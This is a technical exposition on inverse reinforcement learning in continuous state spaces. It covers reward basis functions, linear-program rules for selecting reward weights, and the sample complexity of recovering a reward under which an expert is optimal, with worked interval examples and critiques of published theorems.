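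For example, suppose the state s lies between −1 and 1. In every state, one action draws the next state s′ from the density (1 + s′)/2 and the other from (1 − s′)/2. Both densities are a constant plus a multiple of s′. The projection of the reward s³ onto functions of this form is 0.6s, and the expected reward after the first action is 1/5 under both rewards. The two rewards differ by 0.4 at s = 1, so the earlier bound on the loss is 0.8/(1 − γ), but the actual loss is zero.

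The random transitions average the reward over possible next states, so details finer than the spread of those states don't affect expected values. In the interval example, each action leads to a single point, so the next state has no density and the result doesn't apply. Where it does apply, researchers can choose the basis by studying the transitions, without guessing what the expert wants.

The family is infinite, but a computer can keep only the first k functions. For the trigonometric basis, Dexter and colleagues bound a sixth-order derivative of the transition densities (three derivatives in each argument) and show that k then needs to grow only like 1/√ε, where ε limits the omitted coefficients. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 takes about ten times as many functions. The truncation error also enters their sample bounds, which a later section covers.

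### Irrelevant features and missing combinations

In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) tested what happens when the supplied features are a poor basis. In their highway simulator, a "lawful" expert drives fast but does not speed in the right lane. Many of the supplied features are irrelevant to this rule. Their algorithm, FIRL, builds new features by joining supplied ones with a logical "and", keeping those relevant to the expert's policy. They compared FIRL with two linear methods, maximum margin planning (MMP) and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, and with MMPBoost, which adds features by training classifiers.

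| Policy | Actions mispredicted | Distance between feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, started from a relevant speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

Policies from the linear methods drove at less than half the expert's speed, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did little better than chance. MMPBoost constructs extra features, but its standard version did no better than MMP. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the irrelevant features, which MMPBoost cannot remove. When started from a relevant feature, MMPBoost matched the expert's average speed exactly, but its policy still sometimes sped in the right lane.

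A year later, the same researchers used objectworld, a grid scattered with coloured objects, in which the problem with missing combinations can be worked out by hand. Let A equal 1 within three cells of an object with the first outer colour, and let B equal 1 within two cells of an object with the second. The reward is positive where both equal 1, negative where only A does, and zero elsewhere. Suppose the positive and negative values are 1 and −1.

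For any reward of the form c + aA + bB, the quantity

R(both) − R(A only) − R(B only) + R(neither)

is zero. For the true reward it is 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 2. Four values have to make up this difference, so at least one is wrong by 1/2 or more. The reward B − 1/2 achieves this minimum, but it ignores the first colour completely.

Adding the product AB to the basis makes the fit exact, since the true reward is 2AB − A. Papers call this reward nonlinear, but it is linear in the weights once the basis includes AB. Finding the right product is the hard part. On a 32 × 32 grid with two colours, one version of the test supplies 128 indicators, which form 8,128 pairs. With twelve colours, there are 294,528 pairs.

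### Kernel rewards

Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, avoid listing combinations by using a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two feature vectors are. Their reward is

R(x) = c_1k(x, x_1) + … + c_mk(x, x_m),

where x_1 to x_m are chosen feature vectors called inducing points. Their basic kernel is a Gaussian bump with a separate width for each feature. Once the widths are set, this is the same linear form as before, with m bumps as the basis. The algorithm also learns the widths, and a feature whose bump becomes very wide has almost no effect on the reward. This removes irrelevant features, though it makes the fitting problem non-convex.

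The localized basis functions are centred on states from the expert's demonstrations and some additional random states, so their number doesn't have to grow exponentially with dimension. Sixteen demonstrations of eight states each supply at most 128 centres. There must still be enough centres to cover the feature values where the reward varies.

Such a finite sum can also be the exact answer to a search over an infinite-dimensional function space. A kernel defines a space of functions with a norm, which measures their size. With a Gaussian kernel, rougher functions have a larger norm. If we want the smallest function whose values at m points x_j meet certain conditions, we can write any candidate as a weighted sum of the m kernel functions k(·, x_j) plus a remainder orthogonal to all of them. A function's value at x_j is its inner product with k(·, x_j), so the remainder is zero at all m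 points. Removing a nonzero remainder makes the function smaller without changing its values at those points, so the smallest function is a weighted sum of the m kernel functions.

The same argument applies in inverse reinforcement learning, where the conditions concern discounted sums of rewards instead of rewards at single points. Each tested inequality contributes one basis function, which is the discounted sum of the kernel over the states visited after the expert's action, minus the same sum for the alternative action. A thousand inequalities therefore need at most a thousand weights. Alkır and colleagues use a kernel space of this kind for their infinite-dimensional rewards. Levine and colleagues instead fix the inducing points in advance and assume, as an approximation, that the rewards at those points determine the rewards elsewhere.

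The objectworld tests used demonstrations of length eight from a noisy expert, and each test was repeated in eight random environments. With 16 or more demonstrations, the kernel method learned rewards that led to policies as good as those from the true reward. It also consistently beat a linear maximum entropy method, which treats paths with higher reward as exponentially more likely. On a highway where the driver should slow down near police cars, the kernel method was only slightly better on the training road when the features were discrete, but much better on new roads.

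Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these tests to be difficult for linear rewards. They expect the linear maximum entropy method to perform comparably when good features are known. The results are therefore evidence against the features supplied to the linear methods, not against linearity in the weights.

### A basis learned from earlier tasks

*Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) learns the basis functions before using any demonstrations. The agent first practises several tasks with known rewards in the same environment. A neural network learns functions φ shared across the tasks and a weight vector for each task, so that their inner product predicts that task's reward. The agent then keeps φ fixed while it learns from the expert's demonstrations. It starts from the average of the earlier weight vectors, then adjusts the weights and its successor features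 (the expected discounted sum of basis values after a given state and action) to make the expert's actions likely.

In one test, the agent practised collecting one type of fruit per task. The expert then showed a new preference for 80% red fruit, 20% orange and no green. After 10,000 demonstrations, the learned policy's return was 15 below the expert's return of 40. This gap was large, but it was the smallest among the methods compared. The method beat the other methods' final scores with less than a third of the demonstrations. In a highway simulator, its error in predicting the reward fell below that of the other methods after one demonstration.

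The fruit test suits a linear basis because a mixed preference is close to a weighted sum of the rewards the agent had already practised. Practice didn't account for all of the improvement, since a version without it still matched or beat all three competing methods in the fruit and highway tests. That version did poorly in a harder roundabout simulator. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, which is that the researcher has to design practice tasks relevant to the expert's goal instead of choosing basis functions by hand.

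### Rewards based on distance

Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the reward to −d²/2, where d is the distance between a state's feature vector φ(s) and a learned point θ. In ordinary flat space this expands to

φ(s)·θ − ‖φ(s)‖²/2 − ‖θ‖²/2.

The last term is the same in every state, and the middle term is an extra basis function with a fixed weight. The flat version is therefore still almost a linear reward. In hyperbolic space, which is negatively curved, the distance doesn't expand this way, and the effect of one feature can depend on the value of another.

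Over 16 repeats on a 32 × 32 objectworld with 50 objects, both hyperbolic versions produced better policies than the linear, flat-distance and neural-network rewards. The linear method again received only the distances to each colour, without any products of indicators.

The researchers also fitted the models to 26 recorded walks through a museum gallery. The features were the distances to 13 exhibits and the visitor's two coordinates. A hyperbolic reward with 15 parameters predicted the walks best, ahead of a neural network with 1,601, but the test set had only four walks. The linear reward also had 15 parameters, so the hyperbolic reward's advantage over it came from its functional form.

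For each pair of exhibits, Rusu and colleagues calculated the same four-value combination as for objectworld above. In the best hyperbolic model, it was larger for pairs that the same visitors tended to approach, with a correlation of 0.52. This suggests that the interactions in the fitted reward reflect real behaviour. The linear reward had no product features, so its combination is zero by construction, and the result doesn't show that a linear method with such features would miss the interactions.

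The hyperbolic reward is harder to fit than one that is linear in its parameters. Rusu and colleagues note that maximum entropy fitting is a convex problem in the linear case. Their reward is not linear in its parameters, and they had to cap the length of each optimisation step to keep the calculation stable. One way to keep the reward linear in its weights would be to fix several reference points in advance and use the squared hyperbolic distance to each as a basis function.

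## From optimality to a linear program in the weights

Given the basis values, optimality is a set of linear inequalities on the weights, one for each pair of a state and an alternative action. Many weight vectors usually satisfy all of these inequalities, so the researcher uses a linear program to choose one.

### The constraint at a single state

Let π be the expert's policy and a any other action available in state s. As in the finite case, R(s) cancels from the condition for Bellman optimality, which leaves a comparison of expected values one step later:

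E[V^π(s′) | s, π(s)] ≥ E[V^π(s′) | s, a].

Substitute V^π = Σ_i w_iV_i^π and move everything to the left:

w_1d_1(s,a) + … + w_kd_k(s,a) ≥ 0, where d_i(s,a) = E[V_i^π(s′) | s, π(s)] − E[V_i^π(s′) | s, a].

d_i(s,a) measures how much more of basis function i the expert collects, from the next step onwards, by following π at s instead of taking action a once. The left side, multiplied by γ, is the expert's action value at s minus that of a. Like the basis values, the d_i don't depend on the weights, so the constraint is linear in w.

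Dexter and colleagues derive the same inequality from the coefficients of the transition densities. For each alternative action, they combine the coefficient matrices into a single matrix F. Multiplying F by the vector of basis functions at s gives the vector of all the d_i(s,a). Once F is known, the constraint at another state requires only the values of the basis functions there, whereas Monte Carlo estimation would need new rollouts.

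### Why one-step departures are enough

The constraint at s only compares the expert with someone who departs from π once, at s, and then returns to it. As with the driver in the first section, ruling out single departures in every state also rules out gains from several. For any other policy π′, the constraint gives

V^π(s) ≥ R(s) + γ E[V^π(s′) | s, π′(s)].

Applying the same inequality repeatedly to the V^π(s′) on the right replaces the expert's policy with π′ one step at a time, and in the limit the right side becomes V^π′(s).

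Each round uses the inequality at the states that π′ has reached, which the expert may never visit. Testing only the expert's states can miss a better policy. In the interval example, an expert who starts at s = 1 stays there forever. The weights (−1.5, 1) give the reward s² − 1.5s, so staying at 1 earns −0.5 at every step, for a total of −1. Going left once and then always right gives about −1.024, so the constraint at s = 1 holds. But going left forever gives about −0.857, which beats the expert. The constraint fails at s = 1/2, where going left a second time is better than going right.

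The argument also bounds the loss from small violations of the constraints. If no constraint is violated by more than δ, each round loses at most γδ, with later rounds discounted, so the expert is within γδ/(1 − γ) of optimal.

### The cone of feasible weights

In the interval example, going right leads to (s + 1)/2 and going left leads to s/2. The two destinations are always 1/2 apart, and V_1 has slope 4/3, so d_1 = 2/3 in every state. Expanding the earlier formula for V_2 gives (10 + 8s + 24s²)/21, and the difference between the two destinations is d_2 = (10 + 12s)/21. After multiplying by 21, the constraint is

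14w_1 + (10 + 12s)w_2 ≥ 0 for all s from 0 to 1.

For fixed weights, the left side is a straight line in s. If it is non-negative at both ends of the interval, it is non-negative everywhere in between, so two constraints do the work of infinitely many:

14w_1 + 10w_2 ≥ 0 and 14w_1 + 22w_2 ≥ 0.

The feasible weights form a cone with its tip at the origin and edges along (−5, 7) and (11, −7). Its opening angle is about 158 degrees, so 44% of directions in the plane make the expert's policy optimal. For weights on the first edge, the expert is indifferent between the two actions at s = 0, and for weights on the second edge, at s = 1.

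Rewards inside this cone can have quite different shapes. The reward s + s² rises all the way to 1, s − 0.6s² peaks at 5/6 and then declines, and s² − 0.7s is negative everywhere between 0 and 0.7. Going right is strictly best in every state under all three. At s = 5/6, a step right overshoots the peak of s − 0.6s², but a step left leads to 5/12, where the reward is even lower.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe such solution sets geometrically. They work with a finite table of states, but the same geometry applies to basis weights. The coefficients (d_1, …, d_k) of each constraint define a point. A weight vector is feasible if all the points lie on one side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to the vector, or on the plane. The feasible weights therefore depend on where the origin lies relative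 to the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex set that contains them all.

If the origin is in the interior of the hull, only w = 0 is feasible. This happened with the single basis function s − 0.65s², where the points are numbers ranging from −0.014 to 0.357, with zero in between. If the origin is outside the hull, some weights make the expert strictly better than every alternative, as in the interval example, where the points lie on a segment from (14, 10)/21 to (14, 22)/21. If the origin is exactly on the boundary, there are non-zero solutions, but each leaves the expert tied with an alternative somewhere, as with the driver who always stays put, in the lane or on the shoulder. Komanduru and Honorio exclude these boundary problems because a tiny error in the estimated transitions can put the origin inside or outside the hull, so no finite sample is enough.

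### Ng and Russell's program

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell turn their preference for rewards that set the expert apart into a linear program. For large state spaces they choose the weights that

maximise Σ_{s in S_0} min_{a ≠ π(s)} p( Σ_i w_id_i(s,a) ) subject to |w_i| ≤ 1 for every i,

where p(x) = x if x ≥ 0 and p(x) = 2x if x < 0.

S_0 is a finite sample of states. How many it needs is a question for the next section.

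At each state, the minimum selects the alternative action closest in value to the expert's. In his lecture slides, Parr gives a variant for finite problems that sums the advantages over all the alternatives. The difference matters when there are three or more actions. Suppose one weight vector gives the expert advantages of 5 and 0.1 over two alternatives, and another gives 2 and 2. Maximizing the sum selects the first vector, even though the expert barely beats one of the alternatives under it, while maximizing the minimum selects the second.

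The weights are bounded because doubling w doubles every advantage. Without bounds, the objective would have no maximum whenever some weights make it positive. Bounding each weight separately also keeps the problem linear, since |w_i| ≤ 1 is equivalent to the linear inequalities −1 ≤ w_i and w_i ≤ 1.

The function p replaces the hard requirement of optimality. In Ng and Russell's program for finite tables, as Komanduru and Honorio restate it, every advantage must be non-negative. That is safe when the reward can take any value in any state, because the expert's true reward is then among the candidates. With a limited basis it may not be, and Parr's slides give this as the reason for the soft penalty. For the basis function s − 0.65s², the hard constraints leave only w = 0. With the penalty and the sampled states 0, 1/2 and 1, the weight w = 1 scores

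0.357 + 0.171 − 2 × 0.014 = 0.5.

Negative weights give a negative objective value, so the program returns w = 1. This is the closest this basis can come to the true reward, s − 0.63s², though it slightly violates the constraint at s = 1.

The penalty can also lead the program to violate a constraint when exact solutions exist. Suppose that S_0 has two states, each with one alternative action, and that the expert's action has an advantage of 10w_1 at one and w_2 − 2w_1 at the other. The weights (0.25, 1) make both advantages positive, and the best score without a violation is 5, at (0.5, 1). But (1, 1) scores 10 − 2 = 8, so the program returns weights under which the expert's action at the second state is a mistake. The factor in p would have to exceed 5 to prevent this. A violated constraint in the output therefore does not prove that the basis is inadequate. The researcher can test whether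 it is by solving the problem again with hard constraints and seeing whether any non-zero weights satisfy them.

### Rewriting the minimum and the penalty

The objective contains a minimum and a function with a kink, neither of which a linear program accepts directly. Both disappear with one extra variable per sampled state. The penalty is itself a minimum, p(x) = min(x, 2x), since 2x is the smaller of the two exactly when x is negative. So for each s in S_0, add a variable z_s and require, for every alternative action a,

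z_s ≤ Σ_i w_id_i(s,a) and z_s ≤ 2 Σ_i w_id_i(s,a).

The linear program then maximises the sum of the z_s. At the optimum, each z_s equals the lowest of its upper limits, which is the penalised smallest advantage at s.

This works because violations count for more than gains. If they counted half as much as gains, p would be the larger of x and x/2, and linear inequalities can't cap z_s at the larger of two limits. The objective would no longer be concave, and the solver could get stuck at a local maximum.

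With N sampled states, m actions and k basis functions, the program has N + k variables and 2N(m − 1) inequalities, plus the 2k bounds on the weights. For 5,000 states, three actions and 26 basis functions, that comes to 5,026 variables and 20,000 inequalities, which an ordinary solver handles easily. Computing the d_i usually takes far more work than solving the program.

### Two answers for the same expert

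For the interval example with S_0 = {0, 1/2, 1}, the three advantages are

(14w_1 + 10w_2)/21, (14w_1 + 16w_2)/21 and (14w_1 + 22w_2)/21.

The three advantages add up to (42w_1 + 48w_2)/21. Both coefficients are positive, so the program sets both weights to their upper bound of 1, which gives a total advantage of 30/7. All three advantages are positive at these weights, so the penalty does not apply. Any other sample of states gives the same weights, because d_1 and d_2 are positive everywhere on the interval.

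The program gives this answer no matter which weights inside the cone produced the behaviour. For example, experts with the rewards s − 0.6s² and s² − 0.7s both always go right, and the program can't distinguish them because it uses only the expert's policy.

Another reasonable rule is to choose the smallest weights that make the expert clearly better, by minimising |w_1| + |w_2| while requiring an advantage of at least 1 at each of the three states. At s = 0 this means 14w_1 + 10w_2 ≥ 21. The left side is at most 14(|w_1| + |w_2|), so |w_1| + |w_2| must be at least 1.5, and it equals 1.5 only at (1.5, 0). Those weights also satisfy the other two constraints, so the recovered reward is now 1.5s, with no quadratic term.

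The rewards s + s² and 1.5s differ only because of the selection rule. Both make the expert optimal in every state, and both come from the same policy, transitions and basis.

### What each selection rule assumes

The table adds two other rules. For each, the advantage is over going left, the only alternative action.

| Selection rule | Weights returned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total advantage, each weight between −1 and 1 | (1, 1) | s + s² |
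| Smallest sum of absolute weights, advantage at least 1 everywhere | (1.5, 0) | 1.5s |
| Largest worst-case advantage, w_1² + w_2² at most 1 | (0.81, 0.58) | 0.81s + 0.58s² |
| Integral of the advantage over the states equal to 1 | any point between (−2.5, 3.5) and (5.5, −3.5) | undetermined |

Maximising the total advantage rules out w = 0 whenever some weights give a positive score. It allows ties and, with the soft penalty, mistakes. It assumes that a good explanation makes the expert's choices matter a lot on average over the sampled states, which can be false. For example, an expert with the reward s − 0.63s² gains almost nothing by going right at s = 1, and this rule will never return such a reward.

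With two actions and no violations, the total is a linear function of the weights, so the maximum lies at a corner of the box. Each weight that affects the total is then 1 or −1. The solution gives the signs of these weights, but it can't make one a third as large as another. Extra actions and penalties make the objective piecewise linear, and the maximum can then lie away from the corners.

In the program for finite tables, Ng and Russell also subtract λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, to favour simple solutions. In the interval example, the total advantage is 2w_1 + 2.29w_2. With the same penalty applied to the weights, the program returns (1, 1) when λ is below 2, (0, 1) when λ is between 2 and 2.29, and (0, 0) above that. The weights (0, 1) give the reward s², so a preference for few non-zero weights selects s² when combined with the total advantage. It selects s when combined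 with a fixed margin. The results differ because the total depends on the average state, where s² contributes more (16 against 14), while the margin depends on the worst state, s = 0, where s contributes more (14 against 10).

### The fixed margin and its evidence

Komanduru and Honorio proposed the fixed-margin rule for finite state spaces, and Dexter and colleagues extended it to continuous ones. Dexter and colleagues test a finite set of states chosen so that every point of the interval is close to one of them. The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values, also becomes linear if we write each w_i as u_i − v_i, with u_i and v_i non-negative, and minimise the sum of all the u_i and v_i.

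The choice of 1 as the margin is arbitrary. If w has ℓ1 norm 1 and a smallest advantage of β, then w/β has a smallest advantage of 1 and norm 1/β. Minimising the norm for a fixed margin is therefore the same as maximising the smallest advantage for a fixed norm. In the interval example, the largest possible β is 2/3, so the minimum norm is 1/β = 1.5.

This rule excludes every reward that leaves a tie at a tested state, including the zero reward. No weights can satisfy it when a tie is unavoidable. For example, if a car is against a wall and two actions leave it in the same place, every d_i is zero at that state, so the advantage cannot be 1. Komanduru and Honorio assume that no such pair exists. In practice, the researcher has to remove these pairs before solving and decide how to handle near-ties, which force the weights to be very large.

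Komanduru and Honorio compared the rule with Ng and Russell's finite program on randomly generated problems, 30 with five states and five actions and 30 with seven of each. They estimated the transitions from samples, gave both programs the same estimates, and then checked whether the expert was optimal under the true transitions. The fixed-margin rule reached 100% success with slightly more samples than their theorem gives as sufficient, while the original program succeeded far less often.

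A plausible explanation is that the original program only requires advantages of at least zero. It can accept an estimated advantage of exactly zero at one state to get a larger one elsewhere, and a small estimation error can then make the true advantage negative. A margin leaves room for such errors. The researchers checked that every test problem had a strictly optimal solution, which favours the margin. The discount factor was only 0.1, so little beyond the next two steps affected the result. Success meant only that the expert was optimal under the recovered reward, which need not resemble the true one.

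### Round bounds and fixed integrals

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm bounds the 2-norm (ordinary length) of the weight vector. In the form Parr gives, it maximises a margin t such that w·μ for the expert exceeds w·μ for each rival policy by at least t. It compares whole policies from a given starting distribution and finds the rivals through an iterative procedure described in a later section. The table entry instead applies the same bound to one-step advantages. If "always left" is the only rival policy and all starting states are equally likely, the whole-policy version returns (0.71, 0.71), the same direction as Ng and Russell's program.

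A circle has no corners, so a 2-norm bound favours neither weights of zero nor weights of equal size. Choosing this bound assumes that all the basis functions may matter, each in proportion to how well it separates the expert from the rivals. The bound is a quadratic constraint, so the problem is no longer a linear program.

Changing only the shape of the bound can change which weights are optimal. When the worst-case advantage on the interval is maximised, limiting the sum of absolute weights to 1 gives (1, 0), limiting the Euclidean length of the weight vector to 1 gives (0.81, 0.58), and limiting the size of each weight to 1 gives (1, 1).

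All three bounds also depend on the scale of the basis functions. Replacing the basis function s with s/2 leaves the same rewards available, but the coefficient 14 becomes 7 and the fixed-margin rule returns the weights (0, 2.1). The recovered reward changes from 1.5s to 2.1s². It therefore makes sense to rescale the basis functions to a common size before applying any of these rules, although how to define that size is also a choice.

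Kamoutsi and colleagues use a normalisation that doesn't depend on these units. They require that the integral of c − T*u over all states and actions equal 1, where c is the cost, u is the value function and T*u at a state and action is u(s) − γE[u(s′) | s, a]. When u is the expert's expected cost, the integrand is the extra cost of taking action a once, which equals γ times the advantage used here. The integral is then zero for a constant cost, or any other cost that makes all actions equally good in every state, so the normalisation excludes these costs.

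Their proof for constant costs has a gap, though. It needs u to equal the optimal cost in every state, but the other conditions only ensure this where the starting distribution puts probability. For example, if every action leaves the state unchanged and the process always starts at 1, the conditions don't rule out constant costs, because u can be too low elsewhere. The gap disappears if the starting distribution covers the whole state space, or if u comes from the basis values, because the weights then fix the value in every state.

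Fixing the integral sets the scale of the reward but not its direction. In the interval example, the condition (with the factor γ left out) is 14w_1 + 16w_2 = 21, a line that crosses the cone from one edge to the other, so every feasible direction still has a point on it. The full program of Kamoutsi and colleagues minimises the largest violation and bounds the ℓ1 norms of the cost and value coefficients. But if several weight vectors satisfy all the constraints exactly, they all have zero violation, and which one the solver returns is arbitrary.

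The normalisation also does not rule out reward shaping. Adding v(s) − γE[v(s′) | s, a] to the cost, for any function v, raises the value function by v and leaves the integrand unchanged. Restricting the reward to functions of the state rules out most of these variants, because the added term usually depends on the action.

Kamoutsi and colleagues mention prior knowledge as another way to narrow the choice, for example through restrictions on the shape of the cost. Unlike a norm, such a restriction can add information about the task. For example, a researcher who knows that the reward never decreases on the interval can exclude s − 0.6s².

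### The mountain car

Ng and Russell tried the program on the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to take it straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The state consists of position and velocity, so it is continuous, and the driver can accelerate left, right or not at all.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public replication by Shaz-5, describes the set-up. The true reward is an undiscounted −1 per step until the car reaches the goal. The candidate rewards are weighted sums of 26 Gaussian functions of position alone, so they can't reward or punish speed directly. Ng and Russell reportedly built their model of the transitions on a grid of 120 × 120 positions and velocities, and used about 5,000 states in the objective. With the Gaussian basis, they didn't need a separate reward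 for each of the 14,400 cells, but they still needed a grid to compute the values.

A constant reward on the interval makes all policies equally good, but here a reward of −1 per step favours reaching the goal quickly, because the penalties stop there. With +1 per step, the best policy would be never to arrive. We can therefore infer the sign of a constant reward from the expert's behaviour.

Shaz-5 reports that the recovered function "captures the structure of the true reward", based on its plotted shape. This is a weaker test than computing the best policy for the recovered reward and timing the car under that policy, or measuring the reward's error after removing differences of scale.

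The selection rule may also explain part of this success. If the bumps are evenly spaced and about as wide as the gaps between them, setting all 26 weights to −1 gives a nearly constant negative reward, except near the ends, where the bumps run out. This matches the true reward up to scale, and the weight vector is also at a corner of the box that bounds the weights. Ng and Russell's rule tends to select corners, and departures from the fastest route tend to add time on the road, which pushes the weights towards −1. Similarly, on the interval, the program would recover s + s² perfectly if that were the true reward. A harder test would set the reward to −1 per step on one slope and −0.3 on the other, and check whether the program recovers the ratio.

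## How many states and samples are enough

In the interval example, the weights (1, −0.7) give the reward s − 0.7s². The expert's advantage over going left is then 1/3 − 0.4s, which is positive below s = 5/6 and negative above it. A linear program that tests no state above 5/6 accepts these weights, even though going right is a mistake there.

Random testing would catch this particular error quickly, since the chance that 26 uniformly drawn states all miss the top sixth is below 1%. But the program computes its weights after the researcher has drawn the states, and those weights may fail where few states were drawn. A guarantee therefore has to hold for any weights the program could return.

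A researcher can test enough states either by laying a grid so fine that the advantage can't fall below zero between its points, or by drawing so many random states that large failures become improbable.

### A grid with a smoothness bound

Suppose every state lies within a distance c of a tested state and, when the weights' absolute values sum to 1, the advantage changes by at most ρ per unit of distance. Then the advantage at any state is lower than at the nearest tested state by at most cρ times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

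Dexter and colleagues combine this bound with the fixed-margin rule, which requires an advantage of at least 1 at each tested state and minimises the sum of the absolute weights. They assume that the problem is β-separable, meaning that some weight vector with absolute weights summing to 1 gives the expert an advantage of at least β > 0 over every alternative action in every state. By the rescaling argument given earlier, the absolute weights in the program's solution then sum to at most 1/β. The expert's advantage under these weights is at least 1 at the tested states and falls by at most cρ/β between them, so it stays positive everywhere if cρ < β.

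In the interval example, β = 2/3 and ρ = 4/7. A single test at s = 1/2 has c = 1/2, so cρ = 2/7 and one state is enough. The program returns (0, 1.31), and the expert's advantage under these weights is smallest at s = 0, where it is 0.625. Under the bad weights (1, −0.7), the expert also has an advantage at s = 1/2, but it is only 0.133. These weights would have to be scaled up to (7.5, −5.25) to reach a margin of 1, and the program would never return weights that large.

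The guarantee therefore depends on the rule for selecting a reward as well as on the grid. Ng and Russell's program maximises a total over the sampled states, so the advantage can be close to zero at any one of them and negative at a nearby state.

### Estimating the transitions

So far, the advantages were known exactly. Dexter and colleagues assume that the researcher knows the expert's policy but not the transitions, and can draw a next state from any chosen state under any action. On the interval from −1 to 1, they write each transition density as

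P_a(s′|s) = Σ_i Σ_j φ_i(s′) Z_ij φ_j(s),

where the φ_i are orthonormal and each action has its own matrix Z of coefficients.

For example, suppose the next state s′ has density (1 + cos πs′)/2 under the expert's action, which is highest in the middle of the state space, and density (1 − cos πs′)/2 under the alternative, which is highest at the ends. With φ_1 = 1/√2 and φ_2 = cos πs, the expert's matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.71, 0), and the alternative's has rows (1, 0) and (−0.71, 0).

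The matrix F that gives the advantages is

F = Σ_r γ^r Z_a1^r (Z_a1 − Z_a).

In the example, all terms after the first are zero, and F has rows (0, 0) and (1.41, 0). Multiplying out gives the expert an advantage of w_2 in every state. The problem is β-separable with β = 1.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each action, draw n states uniformly from the interval and one next state from each.
2. Estimate Z_ij, for i and j up to k, by averaging 2φ_i(s′)φ_j(s) over the n pairs. (The factor 2 compensates for the uniform density of 1/2.)
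3. Compute F from the estimated matrices.
4. Solve the fixed-margin linear program at 2/c evenly spaced states, rounded up.

Dexter and colleagues measure the error in a matrix by its largest row sum of absolute values. To keep that below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ (8k²/ε²) log(2k²/δ).

The k² arises because each of the k entries in a row must be accurate to within ε/k, and an average needs k² times as many samples to become k times as accurate. The logarithm accounts for a possible error in any of the k² entries. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 138,000 samples for k = 5 and 5.1 million for k = 25. In simulations with k = 5, 15 and 25, fewer samples were enough.

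The proof also assumes that no product φ_iφ_j exceeds 1 in absolute value. Sines and cosines satisfy this, but rescaled Legendre polynomials exceed 1 near the ends of the interval, so they would need larger constants.

Errors in Z grow when the matrices are multiplied together. If no row sum in any true or estimated matrix exceeds Δ, and each estimate is accurate to within ε, the error in F is at most 2ε/(1 − γΔ)². The grid uses cρ of the margin β, and the linear program tolerates an estimation error in F of up to half the remainder, (β − cρ)/2.

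### The theorem

The main theorem puts these pieces together. It assumes that the problem is β-separable with β > cρ, and that

- (i) the advantage changes at a rate below ρ, for weights with absolute sum 1;
- (ii) the largest row sum of each Z is at most Δ, where Δ < 1/(2γ);
- (iii) the coefficients left out beyond the first k add at most (β − cρ)(1/2 − γΔ)²/8 to any row sum.

For m actions, the algorithm then returns a reward under which the expert is strictly optimal in every state, with probability at least 1 − δ, if n is at least 32k² log(2k²m/δ) and at least

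512 k² log(2k²m/δ) / ((β − cρ)²(1/2 − γΔ)⁴).

For a fixed problem, the number of samples the theorem requires grows like k² log k, with very large constants. In the cosine example with Δ = 1 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 460,000 samples per action when γ = 0.1, and about 118 million when γ = 0.4. But the learner only needs to find out which action gives the higher average of cos πs′. The two averages differ by 1, and with 100 samples per action this difference is already 14 standard errors from zero.

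The finite-state theorem of Komanduru and Honorio has the same structure. There is no grid, so the tolerance for errors in F is β/2. For n states and m actions, the number of samples that suffices is

(64/(αβ²)) · ((n − 1)γ + 1)²/(1 − γ)⁴ · log(4nm/δ),

where α is the smallest probability of reaching any given state from the starting state in one step. These n probabilities sum to at most 1, so α is at most 1/n, and the bound grows at least like n³ unless the researcher can start from any state. Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies it by more than 10,000.

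The number of samples needed inevitably depends to some extent on the size of the problem. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs a large family of β-separable problems and applies Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably any method can use limited data to tell the members of such a family apart.

### The experiments

Dexter and colleagues tested the algorithm on random problems with three actions and γ = 0.7. Each transition density was a mixture of two random polynomial densities in s′, with weights 1 − s² and s². The grid had c = 0.05, giving 40 tested states. The problem in the main experiment had β = 1/26.5.

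If the theorem has the right form, log(1/δ) should increase linearly with n/k², where δ is the observed failure rate. It did for several values of k. The confidence intervals are based on 240 trials according to the figure's caption, but the appendix gives 320 repetitions per setting. In a separate experiment with 160 trials per sample size, problems with smaller β needed far more samples.

A reward counted as correct if the expert had a positive advantage at each of 100 points. In the appendix, this check uses the estimated matrix. Weights that already satisfy the estimated constraints at 40 points would nearly always pass that version, so the true matrix was probably intended. For several problems, direct simulation of the discounted rewards also confirmed that the expert's action was better at all 100 starting points.

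### A hidden limit on the discount factor

Condition (ii) is more restrictive than it looks, because it requires γ < 1/2 whenever the orthonormal basis contains the constant function. This follows from a short calculation that Dexter and colleagues do not give.

The probabilities of all next states must sum to one, so ∫P_a(s′|s) ds′ = 1 for every s. On the interval from −1 to 1, the orthonormal constant is φ_1 = 1/√2, whose integral is √2. Every other basis function is orthogonal to it and therefore integrates to zero. Integrating the series for P_a over s′ leaves only the terms with i = 1:

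√2 Σ_j Z_1j φ_j(s) = 1 for every s.

The right side is √2 φ_1(s), so Z_11 = 1 and every other entry in the first row is zero. The absolute sum of that row is 1, so Δ must be at least 1. The condition Δ < 1/(2γ) then requires γ < 1/2, so a reward five steps away counts for at most about 3% of the same reward now.

In their section on the trigonometric basis, Dexter and colleagues write the constant function as 1. The square of this function integrates to 2, so the basis isn't orthonormal, and multiplying the matrices no longer gives the density after several steps. Z_11 would be 1/2 with this scaling, which therefore only seems to allow a larger γ.

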